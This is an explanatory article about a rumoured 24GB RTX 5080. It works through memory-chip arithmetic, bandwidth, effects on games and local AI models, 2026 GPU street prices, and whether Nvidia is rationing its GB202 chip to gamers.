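A GPU's memory bus ends in a row of controllers, blocks of circuitry that each handle 32 data lines. Micron, one of the three companies that make GDDR7, gives its chips a matching 32-bit connection. In the usual layout each controller therefore serves one chip, and the card's capacity follows from the width of the bus:

capacity = (bus width ÷ 32) × capacity of each chip

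The RTX 5080 would reach 24GB by using 3GB memory chips instead of 2GB ones. Its GB203 GPU has eight memory controllers and the RTX 5090's GB202 has sixteen, according to Nvidia's whitepaper. Each chip uses 32 bits of the memory bus, so the RTX 5080's 256-bit bus holds eight chips. Eight 2GB chips make the current 16GB, and eight 3GB chips would make 24GB. The RTX 5090 has a 512-bit bus with sixteen 2GB chips, or 32GB. Nvidia leaves a quarter of that bus unused on the RTX 5090 D V2, so that card has a 384-bit bus with twelve 2GB chips, or 24GB.

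Headlines about memory are easy to misread because memory makers quote chip sizes in gigabits, and a byte is eight bits. A "24Gb" chip holds 3GB, and eight of them make a 24GB card.

With 2GB memory chips, a 24GB card would need twelve memory controllers, four more than GB203 has. Nvidia could use a cut-down GB202 instead, but TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GDDR7* includes an earlier rumour that Nvidia would stay with GB203 for the RTX 5080 Super. A GB202 version would also contradict @Zed__Wang's October claim that gaming cards would no longer get that chip.

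### Why the bandwidth would stay the same

Bandwidth follows a similar rule:

bandwidth in GB/s = bus width × data rate in Gbps ÷ 8

Memory bandwidth depends on bus width and data rate, not chip capacity. At the RTX 5080's current data rate of 30Gbps, a 256-bit bus provides 256 × 30 ÷ 8 = 960GB/s with either size of chip.

| Card | Bus width | Memory chips | Capacity | Data rate | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
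| RTX 5080 | 256-bit | 8 × 2GB | 16GB | 30Gbps | 960GB/s |
| Rumoured RTX 5080, at the same data rate | 256-bit | 8 × 3GB | 24GB | 30Gbps | 960GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 384-bit | 12 × 2GB | 24GB | 28Gbps | 1,344GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 512-bit | 16 × 2GB | 32GB | 28Gbps | 1,792GB/s |

The RTX 5090 D V2 would have the same capacity as the rumoured card but 40% more bandwidth. At 60 frames a second, a GPU with 960GB/s can move at most 16GB per frame. The current RTX 5080 could just about read its whole memory once per frame, while a 24GB version could read only two thirds of it. Games don't read all their loaded data every frame, so the extra space would still be useful, mainly for data the GPU will need a little later.

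Nvidia could raise the bandwidth by running the memory faster, and the chips themselves would allow it. Klotz's *Micron joins the 3GB GDDR7 party, introduces 36 Gbps modules for GPUs* lists 3GB chips from Micron at 36Gbps and from Samsung at up to 42.5Gbps, and GDDR7 from SK Hynix at up to 40Gbps. At 36Gbps, the card would reach 1,152GB/s, a fifth more than the current RTX 5080.

The GPU's memory controllers must also support the higher data rate. Klotz mentions overclocks (settings beyond the official speed) of up to 34Gbps on the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5090 D. The RTX 5070 Ti uses GB203, so at least some GB203 chips can probably run at that rate, which would give 1,088GB/s. But Nvidia would have to guarantee that speed on every card sold. kopite7kimi's 2025 leak listed a lower rate of 32Gbps, which would have given 1,024GB/s, about 7% more than the present card. Silva gives no data rate for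 the October version.

### Chips on both sides of the board

Micron's GDDR7 also supports a layout called clamshell, in which two chips share one controller, usually from opposite sides of the circuit board. Each chip then uses 16 data lines instead of 32. GB203 could address sixteen 2GB chips this way, giving it 32GB. The total number of data lines stays at 256, so clamshell adds no bandwidth either.

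Nvidia already sells a 32GB professional card based on GB203, launched in March 2025 with a 256-bit bus, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell*. The card has 4GB per controller, so it almost certainly has two 2GB chips on each. PNY's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell* (2025) gives its bandwidth as 896GB/s, which matches the formula for 256 lines at 28Gbps. The RTX PRO 6000 combines both methods, pairing chips on each controller and using 3GB chips, according to Wccftech's *Micron Confirms 24Gb GDDR7 Modules With 36 Gbps Speeds*. Its 96GB therefore takes 32 chips, two for each of GB202's sixteen controllers.

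Nvidia could technically have built a 32GB RTX 5080 with the 2GB chips it was already buying. But that card would have used a third more memory than a 24GB version and matched the capacity of the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 4500, so Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason not to offer that much in a cheaper gaming card.

### Laptops with 3GB chips

The laptop RTX 5090 is the best evidence that the 3GB swap works on GB203. UltrabookReview names GB203 as its GPU, with 82 of the chip's 84 SMs enabled. StorageReview looked under the heatsink of one such laptop for its *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Mobile Review* and found 3GB Samsung modules soldered around the GPU. The laptop RTX 5080 also uses GB203 but has 16GB, and NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX* page lists 896GB/s of memory bandwidth for both. Nvidia has therefore already shipped this GPU with 16GB and with 24GB at the same bandwidth. Comparing the two laptop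 models doesn't show how the extra memory affects speed, because the RTX 5090 also has 37% more cores.

The laptop RTX 5070 is a closer parallel to a new version of the RTX 5080 that keeps the old name. Lenovo's *GeForce RTX 50 Series Laptops* lists it with 8GB on a 128-bit bus, which means four 2GB chips. Osthoff, writing for the review site Notebookcheck, expected Nvidia to switch to 3GB chips, which would raise the capacity to 12GB, but later reported that rising memory prices had ended the plan. But Nvidia's laptop page now lists the RTX 5070 with either 12GB or 8GB. If Osthoff was right about the cancellation, Nvidia later revived the plan, at least for this model.

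### What board partners would have to change

A partner could probably keep its existing RTX 5080 circuit board, because the number of chips and data lines would stay the same and Samsung's 3GB chip has the same package size as its 2GB predecessor, according to Wccftech's *Samsung’s 24 Gb GDDR7 Memory Can Pave The Way*. A 32GB clamshell card would take much more work, since the partner would have to fit eight more chips on the back of the board, connect them and keep them cool.

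Even a simple swap needs new firmware, the low-level software stored on the card. The firmware includes the memory's size and timings, which are the short waits the chips require between operations. Partners can't write their own because recent GeForce cards accept only firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed. Nvidia may also supply the memory. The partner who reportedly could not order GB202 in October described the GPU and its 32GB of memory as a single order. If the RTX 5080 works the same way, Nvidia decides which size of memory chip a partner receives.

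The partner would then have to test that the memory runs without errors at full speed and when hot, and repeat the tests for each supplier. Klotz reported that Nvidia was already taking 3GB chips from Samsung and SK Hynix and would probably add Micron. A faster data rate would make these tests harder to pass, because small flaws in the board's wiring cause more errors at higher speeds.

The cooler and power circuits could stay the same if Nvidia changed only the memory capacity. If Nvidia also raised the power to the 415 watts in Seasonic's listing, 15% above the existing card, partners would have to confirm that their coolers could remove the extra heat. The power connector could stay the same because Nvidia already asks RTX 5080 buyers to use either one cable rated for at least 450 watts or three older eight-pin cables.

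This makes the reported January launch a little less far-fetched than it would be for a new card. Two months is very little time to design a board, but it might be enough to test new memory on an existing one. Partners would still need Nvidia's firmware and the reportedly missing test kits before they could finish.

### What 24GB would do for games

Extra VRAM makes no difference to a game that already fits in the card's memory. A game that doesn't fit has to keep some of its data in the PC's main memory. The GPU fetches that data over PCI Express 5.0, which carries about 64GB a second in each direction, a fifteenth of the speed of the RTX 5080's own memory. If a game needs 18GB and the GPU has to fetch half a gigabyte of the overflow during one frame, the transfer takes about 8 milliseconds, nearly half the time available at 60 frames a second. A 24GB card would read the same data from its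 own memory in about half a millisecond.

Most games tested around the RTX 5080's launch probably stayed below its 16GB limit. Tom's Hardware found in 2025 that *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* needs more than 8GB at maximum settings, but that 16GB cards, including the RTX 5080, had no trouble. The exceptions involve path tracing, a demanding form of ray tracing that follows light through many bounces. Notebookcheck warned in its RTX 5080 review that the 16GB limit could bring the card "to its knees" with very intense path tracing at high resolutions.

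Path tracing uses more memory partly because the GPU must store a map of the scene's geometry to find quickly what each ray of light hits. Higher resolutions use more too, because the GPU keeps several full-size images in memory while it builds each frame. But path tracing also needs a lot of arithmetic, and 24GB would not help with that. A fair test would compare two cards with the same GPU, speeds and power limit but different amounts of memory. No such pair of desktop RTX 5080s has gone on sale, so Notebookcheck's warning is a reason to expect some benefit in extreme cases but doesn't show how large it would be.

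Game developers can also reduce the memory a scene needs. Nvidia claims in its whitepaper that new ways of storing geometry save several hundred megabytes in typical scenes built with Nanite, a system for very detailed 3D models, and that hair takes roughly a fifth of the memory it did with an older method. Such techniques could delay when 16GB becomes too little, although developers may use the saved memory for more detail. For someone who plans to keep a card for five years, 24GB would mostly be protection in case games come to need more than 16GB.

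### What 24GB would do for AI models at home

The benefit is easier to calculate for AI models, because a model's size on disk is close to the memory it needs. At 4 bits each, 32 billion parameters take 16 billion bytes, or 16GB. They would just fit on a 16GB graphics card, which holds about 17.2 billion bytes because memory makers count in powers of two. But four-bit formats also store scaling factors to recover some of the lost precision. Nvidia's NVFP4 format adds one eight-bit factor for every 16 parameters, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per parameter and the total to 18GB. That is more than the 16GB card can hold, even before counting the extra memory needed to run the model.

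A running language model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working with. For every token, a word or piece of a word, it stores numbers in each of its layers. A typical design with 32 billion parameters might have 64 layers and store 2,048 two-byte numbers in each, or about 262,000 bytes per token. A 24GB card would have nearly 8 billion bytes left after loading the 18GB of parameters. If one billion were set aside for the screen and other software, the rest would hold about 26,000 tokens, enough for a long report.

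The 16GB card can still run the model if some of the parameters stay in the PC's main memory, but it will be much slower. Reading all 18GB for each new token takes 19 milliseconds at 960GB/s, which limits the 24GB card to about 53 tokens a second. If 4GB of those parameters had to cross the PCI Express connection for each token, the transfer alone would take over 60 milliseconds, and the limit would fall to about 13 tokens a second. Software can have the PC's main processor do that part of the calculation instead, but then the speed of main memory limits performance, usually to a similar level.

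This advantage applies to a fairly narrow range of models. With 2GB reserved for context and other software, a 16GB card can hold about 27 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each, and a 24GB card about 42 billion. Smaller models fit on either card, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs almost 40GB and fits on neither. The larger card could also run a small model at higher precision or with a longer context.

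Coarser number formats can make the extra memory less important. In FP16, the image generator FLUX.dev would only just fit on a 24GB RTX 5080. Nvidia reports that the older RTX 4090, which also has 24GB, takes 15 seconds to make an image with the FP16 version. But the FP4 version already fits on the 16GB RTX 5080, so a buyer content with its image quality would gain little from the larger card. StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Review* describes the 16GB model as capable enough for creators who dabble in AI, and recommends the RTX 5090 for heavier work.

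### What the extra memory would not improve

GB203 has no spare cores, so a 24GB RTX 5080 would have the same peak arithmetic rate and ray tracing speed as the present card unless Nvidia raised the clock speed. Similarly, Nvidia lists the same AI performance rating and bandwidth for the 8GB and 12GB versions of the laptop RTX 5070.

Despite its 32GB of memory, the RTX 5090 could not hold 60 frames a second at ultra settings when TechSpot tested it at resolutions above 4K. This was true even with upscaling, which draws each frame at a lower resolution and then enlarges it. A 24GB RTX 5080 would have less memory and about half as many processing cores.

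## What replacing the RTX 5090 would mean

### Three meanings of "flagship"

News sites described the 24GB RTX 5080 as Nvidia's next gaming flagship. A flagship could be the fastest gaming card Nvidia has ever sold, the fastest it still makes, or the fastest a buyer can find near its launch price. When supply is normal, one card can be all three.

The rumoured card could have become the fastest card still in production only if Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 5090, which Fisher denied. Even then, it would not have been the fastest ever sold, because the RTX 5090 is much faster.

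The 24GB card could also have become the fastest on sale near its launch price, even with the RTX 5090 still in production. At the end of August, TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)* (2026) compared the lowest American prices of 14 cards with their launch prices. Even the smallest markup was 15%, on the Radeon RX 9070 from Nvidia's rival AMD, and the RTX 5080 cost 55% more than at launch. Nvidia could have closed this gap by setting the new card's launch price close to what shops were already charging.

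People also use the word more loosely, for the best card a gamer might realistically buy. On 2 November TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) described the RTX 5080 as having "effectively become Nvidia's top gaming option" because the RTX 5090 was scarce. In this loose sense, the existing 16GB RTX 5080 already had the position that the factory notice gave to the 24GB model.

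### The measured gap

When both cards were new, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Founders Edition Review* found the RTX 5090 52% faster on average than the 16GB RTX 5080 at 4K, without ray tracing or upscaling. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Review* found the RTX 5080 34% slower on average across 12 games at 4K. These results are nearly the same, because a card that is 34% slower draws 66 frames for every 100 the faster card draws, which makes the faster card about 52% faster. At that ratio, a game that runs at 40 frames a second on the RTX 5080 would run at about 61 on the RTX 5090.

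The RTX 5090's lead varies with the game and the resolution. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 vs. GeForce RTX 5090* measured a lead of only 36% in *Assassin's Creed Mirage* at 4K, and described the RTX 5080's average of 110 frames a second as quite enough. At 1440p, which has fewer than half the pixels of 4K, KitGuru found the RTX 5080 30% slower, which puts the RTX 5090 43% ahead.

The RTX 5090's lead is only about 50%, despite twice the cores and 87% more memory bandwidth, because some of the work behind each frame doesn't get faster with a bigger GPU. The PC's main processor has to prepare the frame first, and some drawing stages have too little work to keep 170 SMs busy. The lead grows at 4K because higher resolutions give the extra cores more to do.

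Even so, the step down from the RTX 5090 to the RTX 5080 is unusually large. The review site Gamers Nexus wrote that there had probably never been a bigger gap between the top two tiers at launch. Nvidia's previous flagship, the RTX 4090 from 2022, has 24GB of memory and was 13% faster than the RTX 5080 in TechPowerUp's 4K tests. If a 24GB RTX 5080 had replaced the RTX 5090 without being faster than the existing RTX 5080, Nvidia's top gaming card would have had the same amount of memory as its flagship of four years earlier and been slower.

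After running the text-generation test in the Procyon benchmark, Club386 judged the RTX 5090 the best choice for running a language model on a desktop PC but found the RTX 5080 capable too. Memory bandwidth explains much of the difference. With an 18GB model, it limits the RTX 5090 to about 100 tokens a second and a 24GB RTX 5080 to 53. The RTX 5090 can also hold larger models, up to about 57 billion parameters at 4.5 bits each, compared with 42 billion in 24GB.

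### Why 24GB would not close the gap

None of the reports about the 24GB card said it would have more cores. The factory notice, as quoted, mentioned only the memory, and the 2025 leak from kopite7kimi named a version of the same GB203 chip. That chip has no spare cores, so a faster version would need higher clock speeds.

In TechPowerUp's launch review, overclocking made the RTX 5080 12% faster, or 13% with a higher power limit, and the reviewer thought Nvidia could manage about 10% in a mass-produced Super model. A gain of that size would still leave the RTX 5090 38% ahead. GB203 would have to run at nearly 4,000 MHz instead of 2,617 MHz to match it through clock speed alone.

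Memory capacity by itself does little for speed. AMD's older Radeon RX 7900 XTX has 24GB, yet TechPowerUp found the 16GB RTX 5080 15% faster without ray tracing and 61% faster with it. KitGuru measured an 8% lead for the RTX 5080 at 4K.

The extra memory could stop the gap from growing in future games that need more than 16GB, but it would not narrow the gap in most current games.

### Street prices in autumn 2026

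Reports of graphics card prices use different measures. TechSpot finds the lowest in-stock price for a new card in each of ten countries. Other sites give the median of all listings, which is usually higher. HotHardware's *Best GPU Options To Buy As NVIDIA RTX 50 Prices Surge 41%* noted in August that buyers could still find some cards for less than the medians it listed. Headlines often quote one listing, which may be an asking price nobody has paid.

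The RTX 5090 was already expensive before the autumn. The lowest American price TechSpot found rose from $3,500 in February to $4,900 in late August, and the average across the ten countries was 136% above the launch price. By 1 September the American minimum had passed $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) put the lowest German price at over €5,200, about two and a half times the €2,099 launch price.

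In mid-September the usual shops ran out of RTX 5090s. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* found only third-party sellers on Amazon and Newegg, most of them asking between $6,500 and $9,500. The lowest Amazon price, $6,395, came from a seller whose recent reviews included complaints about undelivered orders. When ordinary stock runs out, the lowest price is whatever resellers ask, so it can jump by over $1,000 in days without many people paying the new price. The $8,500 Amazon price in a Tom's Hardware headline on 17 October should be treated with the same caution, although Best Buy's cheapest card in stock had cost over $8,000 a week earlier.

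On November 15, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported prices from $6,599, with Newegg itself selling 11 of the models. The lowest price at a large retailer with that much choice is a fairly reliable minimum, so about $6,600 is a better estimate than $8,500 of the card's price by then.

The RTX 5080 became expensive later. Its lowest American price fell from $1,400 in February to $1,250 in July, then rose to $1,550 in August. By 29 October it had reached $2,000, with limited stock, according to Stockton. A month later, *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week* (Kampman, 2026) recommended a model that cost hundreds of dollars less than the next cheapest. That was a single Cyber Monday offer, and the other cards probably still cost $2,000 or more.

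| Date in 2026 | Card | US price | Multiple of launch price | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late August | RTX 5090 | $4,900 | 2.5 | Lowest in stock |
| Late August | RTX 5080 | $1,550 | 1.6 | Lowest in stock |
| 14 September | RTX 5090 | $6,395 | 3.2 | Lowest on Amazon, from a reseller |
| 17 October | RTX 5090 | $8,500 | 4.3 | Amazon price in a headline |
| 29 October | RTX 5080 | $2,000 | 2.0 | Reported market price |
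| 15 November | RTX 5090 | $6,599 | 3.3 | Lowest of 21 models at Newegg |
| 29 November | RTX 5080 | $1,799 | 1.8 | Single sale offer |

At launch, the RTX 5090 was about 50% faster than the RTX 5080 and cost twice as much. In November it cost more than three times as much as the RTX 5080, with the same speed advantage.

The price of a 24GB RTX 5080 is a guess, but the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti gives a rough guide because Nvidia sells it with either 8GB or 16GB of memory. The 16GB version cost $50 more at launch and $230 more in TechSpot's August figures. If 8GB of extra memory added $230 to a $2,000 RTX 5080, the 24GB card would cost about $2,230. That is more than the RTX 5090 cost at launch, and the card would be about two thirds as fast.

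### Who the rumoured range would suit

Under the factory notice, Nvidia would have sold the 24GB RTX 5080 but neither the RTX 5090 nor the 16GB RTX 5080. People who play at 4K could have managed with that range. TechPowerUp called the RTX 5080 a good 4K card, though some games with ray tracing or path tracing need upscaling or generated frames to run well on it. But these players would have had to pay for 24GB whether they needed it or not. Losing the 16GB card would probably have affected more gamers than losing the RTX 5090, since the 16GB card costs far less and runs most games just as fast as a 24GB version would.

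AI buyers who need 32GB would have lost more. TechSpot attributes the RTX 5090's price largely to its AI performance and memory. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported in September that many of the cards were not going to gamers. Nvidia's 32GB RTX PRO 4500 could hold the same models, but it has half the bandwidth. But buyers who could manage with 24GB would have had a new reason to want an RTX 5080.

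A 24GB RTX 5080 could have hurt gamers by making the card more attractive for AI while the shortage was at its worst. When the 16GB version launched, TechPowerUp suggested that its memory size might even be "a good thing" because it made the card less attractive for AI, leaving more for gamers.

The change would have mattered least to people considering AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT. It has 16GB, launched at $599 and cost $750 in late August, less than half the price of an RTX 5080 at the time. PC Gamer's *GPU prices absolutely are on their way up* found it only slightly slower than the RTX 5070 Ti in most games and capable of running games at 4K. But it is no substitute for an RTX 5090. AMD had decided not to compete at the high end in this generation, so buyers who wanted a card faster than the RTX 5080 could not get one from AMD either.

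### How much gamers would lose

One view is that gamers would lose their top tier of graphics card. Only the RTX 5090 can run some of the most demanding games at 4K without large compromises, and no other company makes a card to replace it. It could also become cheaper if it stayed in production. Newegg's lowest price in November, $6,599, was 18% below Best Buy's lowest five weeks earlier. These were different shops, but the return of stock probably helped lower the price.

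The opposing view is that the RTX 5090 was already too expensive for gamers, so ending production would change nothing for those who were never going to spend $6,599, its November price. That much money would buy three RTX 5080s. In August, when the price was still under $5,000, TechSpot wrote that it was difficult to consider the RTX 5090 a gaming card.

The second view is more convincing for autumn 2026, because so few gamers could have justified buying an RTX 5090. It is weaker over a longer period. If memory and GPUs became plentiful again, an RTX 5090 still in production could return to a price that some enthusiasts would pay, as they did in 2025, while a discontinued one would mostly be available second-hand.

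Most of the recorded reactions from gamers are about prices, and few concern the 24GB card. In the comments under TechSpot's *Graphics Card Prices Are Rising Fast (Again)*, one reader was still happy with an older AMD card, another advised waiting for the AI boom to collapse, and a third complained that Nvidia had spent years getting players used to paying $1,000, then $1,500, then $2,000. These few comments come from one site and predate the October rumour.

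Writers on hardware sites were gloomier still by November. TechRadar's *Nvidia GPU price hike rumor suggests RTX 5070 Ti could end up* relayed a rumour on 10 November that the RTX 5080 would rise to $3,000, and suggested that this could finish off high-end PC gaming. The $1,799 offer on 29 November shows that not every shop had raised its price that far. After the reported cancellation of the 24GB card, TechRadar said that dropping it made sense given the cost of its memory, but that gamers' frustration with Nvidia was boiling over.

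## Whether Nvidia is rationing its largest gaming chip

The leakers said the RTX 5090 was disappearing because Nvidia wanted its GB202 chips for customers who pay more. Many articles treated this as rationing, but cards also become scarce and expensive for other reasons.

### What would count as rationing

A supplier rations a scarce product when it chooses who gets it instead of relying on price alone. A baker with ten loaves and thirty customers can raise the price until only ten people still want one, or ration the loaves by keeping the price the same and choosing who gets them.

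| Explanation | What Nvidia would be doing | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationing | Charging board partners less than the market would bear and choosing who gets chips | Few GB202s for GeForce cards at a steady price, and plenty for RTX PRO cards |
| Plain shortage | Selling all it can make, in the usual proportions | RTX 5090s and RTX PRO 6000s become scarce together |
| Price discrimination | Charging professionals more for much the same chip | A large price gap even when both cards are in stock |
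| End of the product's life | Winding the card down before a successor arrives | Final-order notices to partners and a new generation on the way |

Since 2025, Nvidia has practised price discrimination with GB202, charging far more for the RTX PRO 6000 than for the RTX 5090, although the PRO 6000 has only about a tenth more cores. This gives Nvidia a motive to ration the chip, but a company can charge two prices and still supply everyone. The October rumour fits poorly with a normal end of life for the RTX 5090, because the supposed successor was a slower card from the same generation and Nvidia would have kept making professional cards with the same chip.

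Companies sometimes announce that they are putting some customers first. When the memory maker Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial, its executive Sumit Sadana said the aim was to "improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers", as Lilly recalled in October. Nvidia has announced nothing like that about GB202, so the case against it depends on inference. It usually runs like this:

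1. Nvidia has a limited supply of GB202 chips.
2. A GB202 earns Nvidia more on an RTX PRO card than on an RTX 5090.
3. Professional and AI buyers will take every RTX PRO card Nvidia can make.
4. Nvidia therefore moves chips away from gamers.

### How limited the supply is

In the short run, supply is certainly limited. A wafer spends months in the factory, so Nvidia had to order most of the chips for autumn 2026 by the summer. Over a year or more, the number of GB202s depends on how many wafers TSMC can provide and how many of them Nvidia chooses to use for this chip.

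Jeff Fisher acknowledged in October that supply was tight. In 羽神翼's Chinese-language account, the word for "capacity" follows "supply chain" in brackets, which suggests a problem with manufacturing rather than shipping. The wording doesn't show whether Nvidia was short of GPUs or of the memory used with them.

The claim that AI is crowding out gaming chips is much older than the October rumour. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 series GPU rumored production cut* (2025) relayed a Board Channels post from around late May 2025. According to the post, RTX 50 production lines were full, and the GB300, an AI product for data centres, would soon take some of the wafer capacity. The post estimated that shipments of RTX 50 GPUs to China would fall by 20–30% from May to June, but called the reason "completely unknown". TweakTown presented this as a plan to cut RTX 50 production by that amount to make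 room for the GB300, which goes well beyond the post.

The 2025 post was also about a different kind of competition. A GB300 doesn't contain a GB202, so the two compete for factory space. The leakers of October 2026 claimed that Nvidia was diverting GB202s from one type of card to another, which it could do without shifting factory space to the GB300, and vice versa.

### What a GB202 earns on each card

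Wafer space is one of Nvidia's costs, so it is useful to compare the cards by price per unit of chip area. Nvidia did not announce a launch price for the RTX PRO 6000, but American dealers listed it at about $8,500 in 2025. The table also uses that price for late 2026, which is probably too low because the gaming cards had become much more expensive by then.

| Card | Chip area | Launch price | Launch price per mm² | Late 2026 price | Late 2026 price per mm² |
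|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 378 mm² | $999 | $2.64 | $2,000 | $5.29 |
| RTX 5090 | 750 mm² | $1,999 | $2.67 | $6,599 | $8.80 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 750 mm² | About $8,500 | $11.33 | $8,500, if unchanged | $11.33 |

At launch, the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 sold for almost the same amount per square millimetre of chip, so Nvidia would have gained little by making more of the former instead of the latter. Large chips are somewhat worse value than they appear in the table, because a larger share of them have flaws. The RTX PRO 6000 sold for more than four times as much per square millimetre as either gaming card.

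By November the RTX 5090 had closed most of that gap. The professional card would have needed to cost about $28,000 to keep the lead it had at launch. The RTX 5090 also sold for two thirds more per square millimetre than the RTX 5080, so judging by shop prices, the RTX 5090 would have been an odd card to drop.

The RTX PRO 6000 also has 64GB more memory, which narrows the gap further. At launch prices, the extra memory would have had to cost over $100 a gigabyte to cancel out the price difference of about $6,500. At the RTX 5090's November price, with the professional card still at $8,500, about $30 a gigabyte would have been enough.

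But these are shop prices, and Nvidia splits that money with board partners, distributors and shops. At $6,599, the RTX 5090 is nearly as attractive to Nvidia as a professional card only if Nvidia receives much of the $4,600 added to its price since launch.

### Who keeps the markup

Any company in that chain can keep some of the markup. Nvidia can charge partners more for the GPU, partners can charge distributors more for the card, and shops can raise their own prices. A reseller who buys a card near its launch price can keep almost all of the increase.

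Nvidia's profit margin is a rough test. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia gets $1,600 for each RTX 5090 and spends $800 on it, for a gross margin of 50%. PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* put the card's selling price at over $4,000 in mid-2026, about $2,000 above its launch price. If Nvidia had collected that whole increase and its costs had stayed the same, its margin on the card would have risen to 78%.

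Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, put Nvidia's gross margin on gaming at 58.46% for the quarter that ended in July, based on data from the data service Visible Alpha. That was 1.5 percentage points more than analysts had expected, so Nvidia may have collected some of the markup. But it was far below the 75% that Nvidia (2026) reported for the whole company. The gaming figure also includes cheaper cards, which could hide a large gain on the RTX 5090, so it is weak evidence that partners, shops and resellers kept most of the markup.

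The charge of rationing depends heavily on how much of the $6,599 price of an RTX 5090 goes to Nvidia. If Nvidia receives close to the launch price, it has a strong reason to put the chip in a professional card, and it is turning away gamers who would pay much more. If it receives most of the $6,599, it has much less reason to stop selling the chip to gamers. Critics can't easily argue both that Nvidia receives the high price of the RTX 5090 and that it abandons gamers because they pay too little.

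### Where flawed chips go

Flaws in many GB202 chips may limit how many Nvidia can move to professional cards. Nvidia switches off the faulty sections, along with some working ones, so that every card of the same model has the same number of cores. GB202's 192 SMs come in 96 pairs, of which the RTX PRO 6000 uses 94 and the RTX 5090 uses 85. A chip with five faulty pairs could therefore go in an RTX 5090 but not an RTX PRO 6000.

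Such chips may be fairly rare. Suppose flaws fall at random, with an average of one per 10 square centimetres of silicon. That rate is plausible for a mature process, but it is not a published figure for this one. A GB202 would have 0.75 flaws on average. About 47% would have none, and 96% would have two or fewer. Two flaws can disable at most two pairs of SMs, which the RTX PRO 6000 can spare. At twice that flaw rate, 81% would still have two or fewer.

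The real share of chips that suit only the RTX 5090 must be higher than this, because the RTX PRO 6000 also needs more working cache and Nvidia sorts chips by speed and power use too. But if nearly half of all GB202s are flawless, many RTX 5090s probably contain chips that Nvidia could have used in its most expensive workstation card.

The RTX PRO 5000 could use most of the others. It needs only 110 SMs, or 14,080 cores, and a 384-bit memory bus, so any chip good enough for an RTX 5090 is good enough for this card. Nvidia has made a 72GB version generally available. Its capacity matches twelve memory controllers with two 3GB chips each, so it also needs only three quarters of GB202's memory bus.

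@Zed__Wang listed an RTX PRO 5500 among the cards that would get the chip. That card would presumably fall between the RTX PRO 5000 and the RTX PRO 6000. If so, it would suit chips with about as many working SMs as the RTX 5090 needs.

Flaws therefore do little to guarantee gamers a supply of GB202s. Nvidia may not want to use the chips this way, though, because making an RTX PRO 5000 from an RTX 5090 chip means switching off 60 working SMs. Doing so is worthwhile only if the card brings in enough extra money to cover the cost of its additional memory. Chips with a faulty memory controller can also be used in a gaming card, the RTX 5090 D V2, which also has a 384-bit bus but is sold only in China.

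### How many professional cards Nvidia could sell

The claim that professionals would buy every card Nvidia can make is the least certain part of the argument. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia reported $760 million in revenue from professional visualization, the business that included its workstation cards, up 56% from a year earlier. Even if all of that revenue had come from RTX PRO 6000s at $8,500 each, Nvidia would have sold fewer than 90,000. The true number must have been much lower, since the business also sold cheaper cards and the DGX Spark, a small AI computer.

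To move another 100,000 GB202s a quarter to the RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia would have needed to more than double that business. It might have had to cut the price, which would also have reduced its earnings on the cards it was already selling.

Demand has grown since then. For the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia described demand for its Blackwell workstation products as "robust", according to a statement quoted by Wccftech. Companies also buy RTX PRO cards for servers, and some of those sales may not appear in the workstation figures. For example, Nvidia listed the server edition of the RTX PRO 4500 with its data centre news.

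Stocks of the RTX PRO 6000 would be a better test than revenue. If dealers had plenty of them while the RTX 5090 was sold out, Nvidia would be favouring professional buyers, but it would have little reason to divert more chips to them. If both cards were hard to find, a general shortage would explain much of gamers' difficulty finding cards.

### RTX 5090 cards converted for AI servers

Some AI buyers want the RTX 5090 itself. US export rules keep the most powerful Nvidia products out of China and some other countries, where buyers have turned to gaming cards that arrive through unofficial channels.

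A standard RTX 5090 is poorly suited to servers. Most models are three or more expansion slots thick, and their fans blow much of the heat into the case. Workshops replace the cooler with a thinner one that pushes air out of the back, so several cards can sit side by side. Some also move the GPU and memory to a new circuit board. A clamshell layout could in principle double the memory to 64GB, but only with firmware that recognises the extra chips.

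Conversions increase demand for GB202 chips without increasing the supply. They also make it harder to tell how many chips gamers get, because a card that Nvidia ships as a GeForce may end up in a server. An increase in RTX 5090 shipments could therefore help gamers less than the figures suggest.

In countries where Nvidia can sell its professional cards freely, AI use of the RTX 5090 gives the company another reason to keep the card scarce. A company that buys two RTX 5090s for a server might otherwise have bought an RTX PRO 6000, so Nvidia could want fewer RTX 5090s on the market even if it had GB202s to spare. This reason is weaker in countries under export limits, because rules strict enough to bar the RTX 5090 would normally bar the faster RTX PRO 6000 too. A converted card there rarely replaces a legal sale.

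### Nvidia's revenue from gaming and data centres

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It did not report a separate figure for gaming, which it has included in a segment called Edge Computing since the quarter that ended in April. Our World in Data (2026), a research site, compared eight quarters that Nvidia had reported under both the old and new segments and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of several old segments, including gaming and professional visualization.

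| Quarter ended | Data centre | Edge Computing | Edge Computing's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $6.4 billion | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5% |
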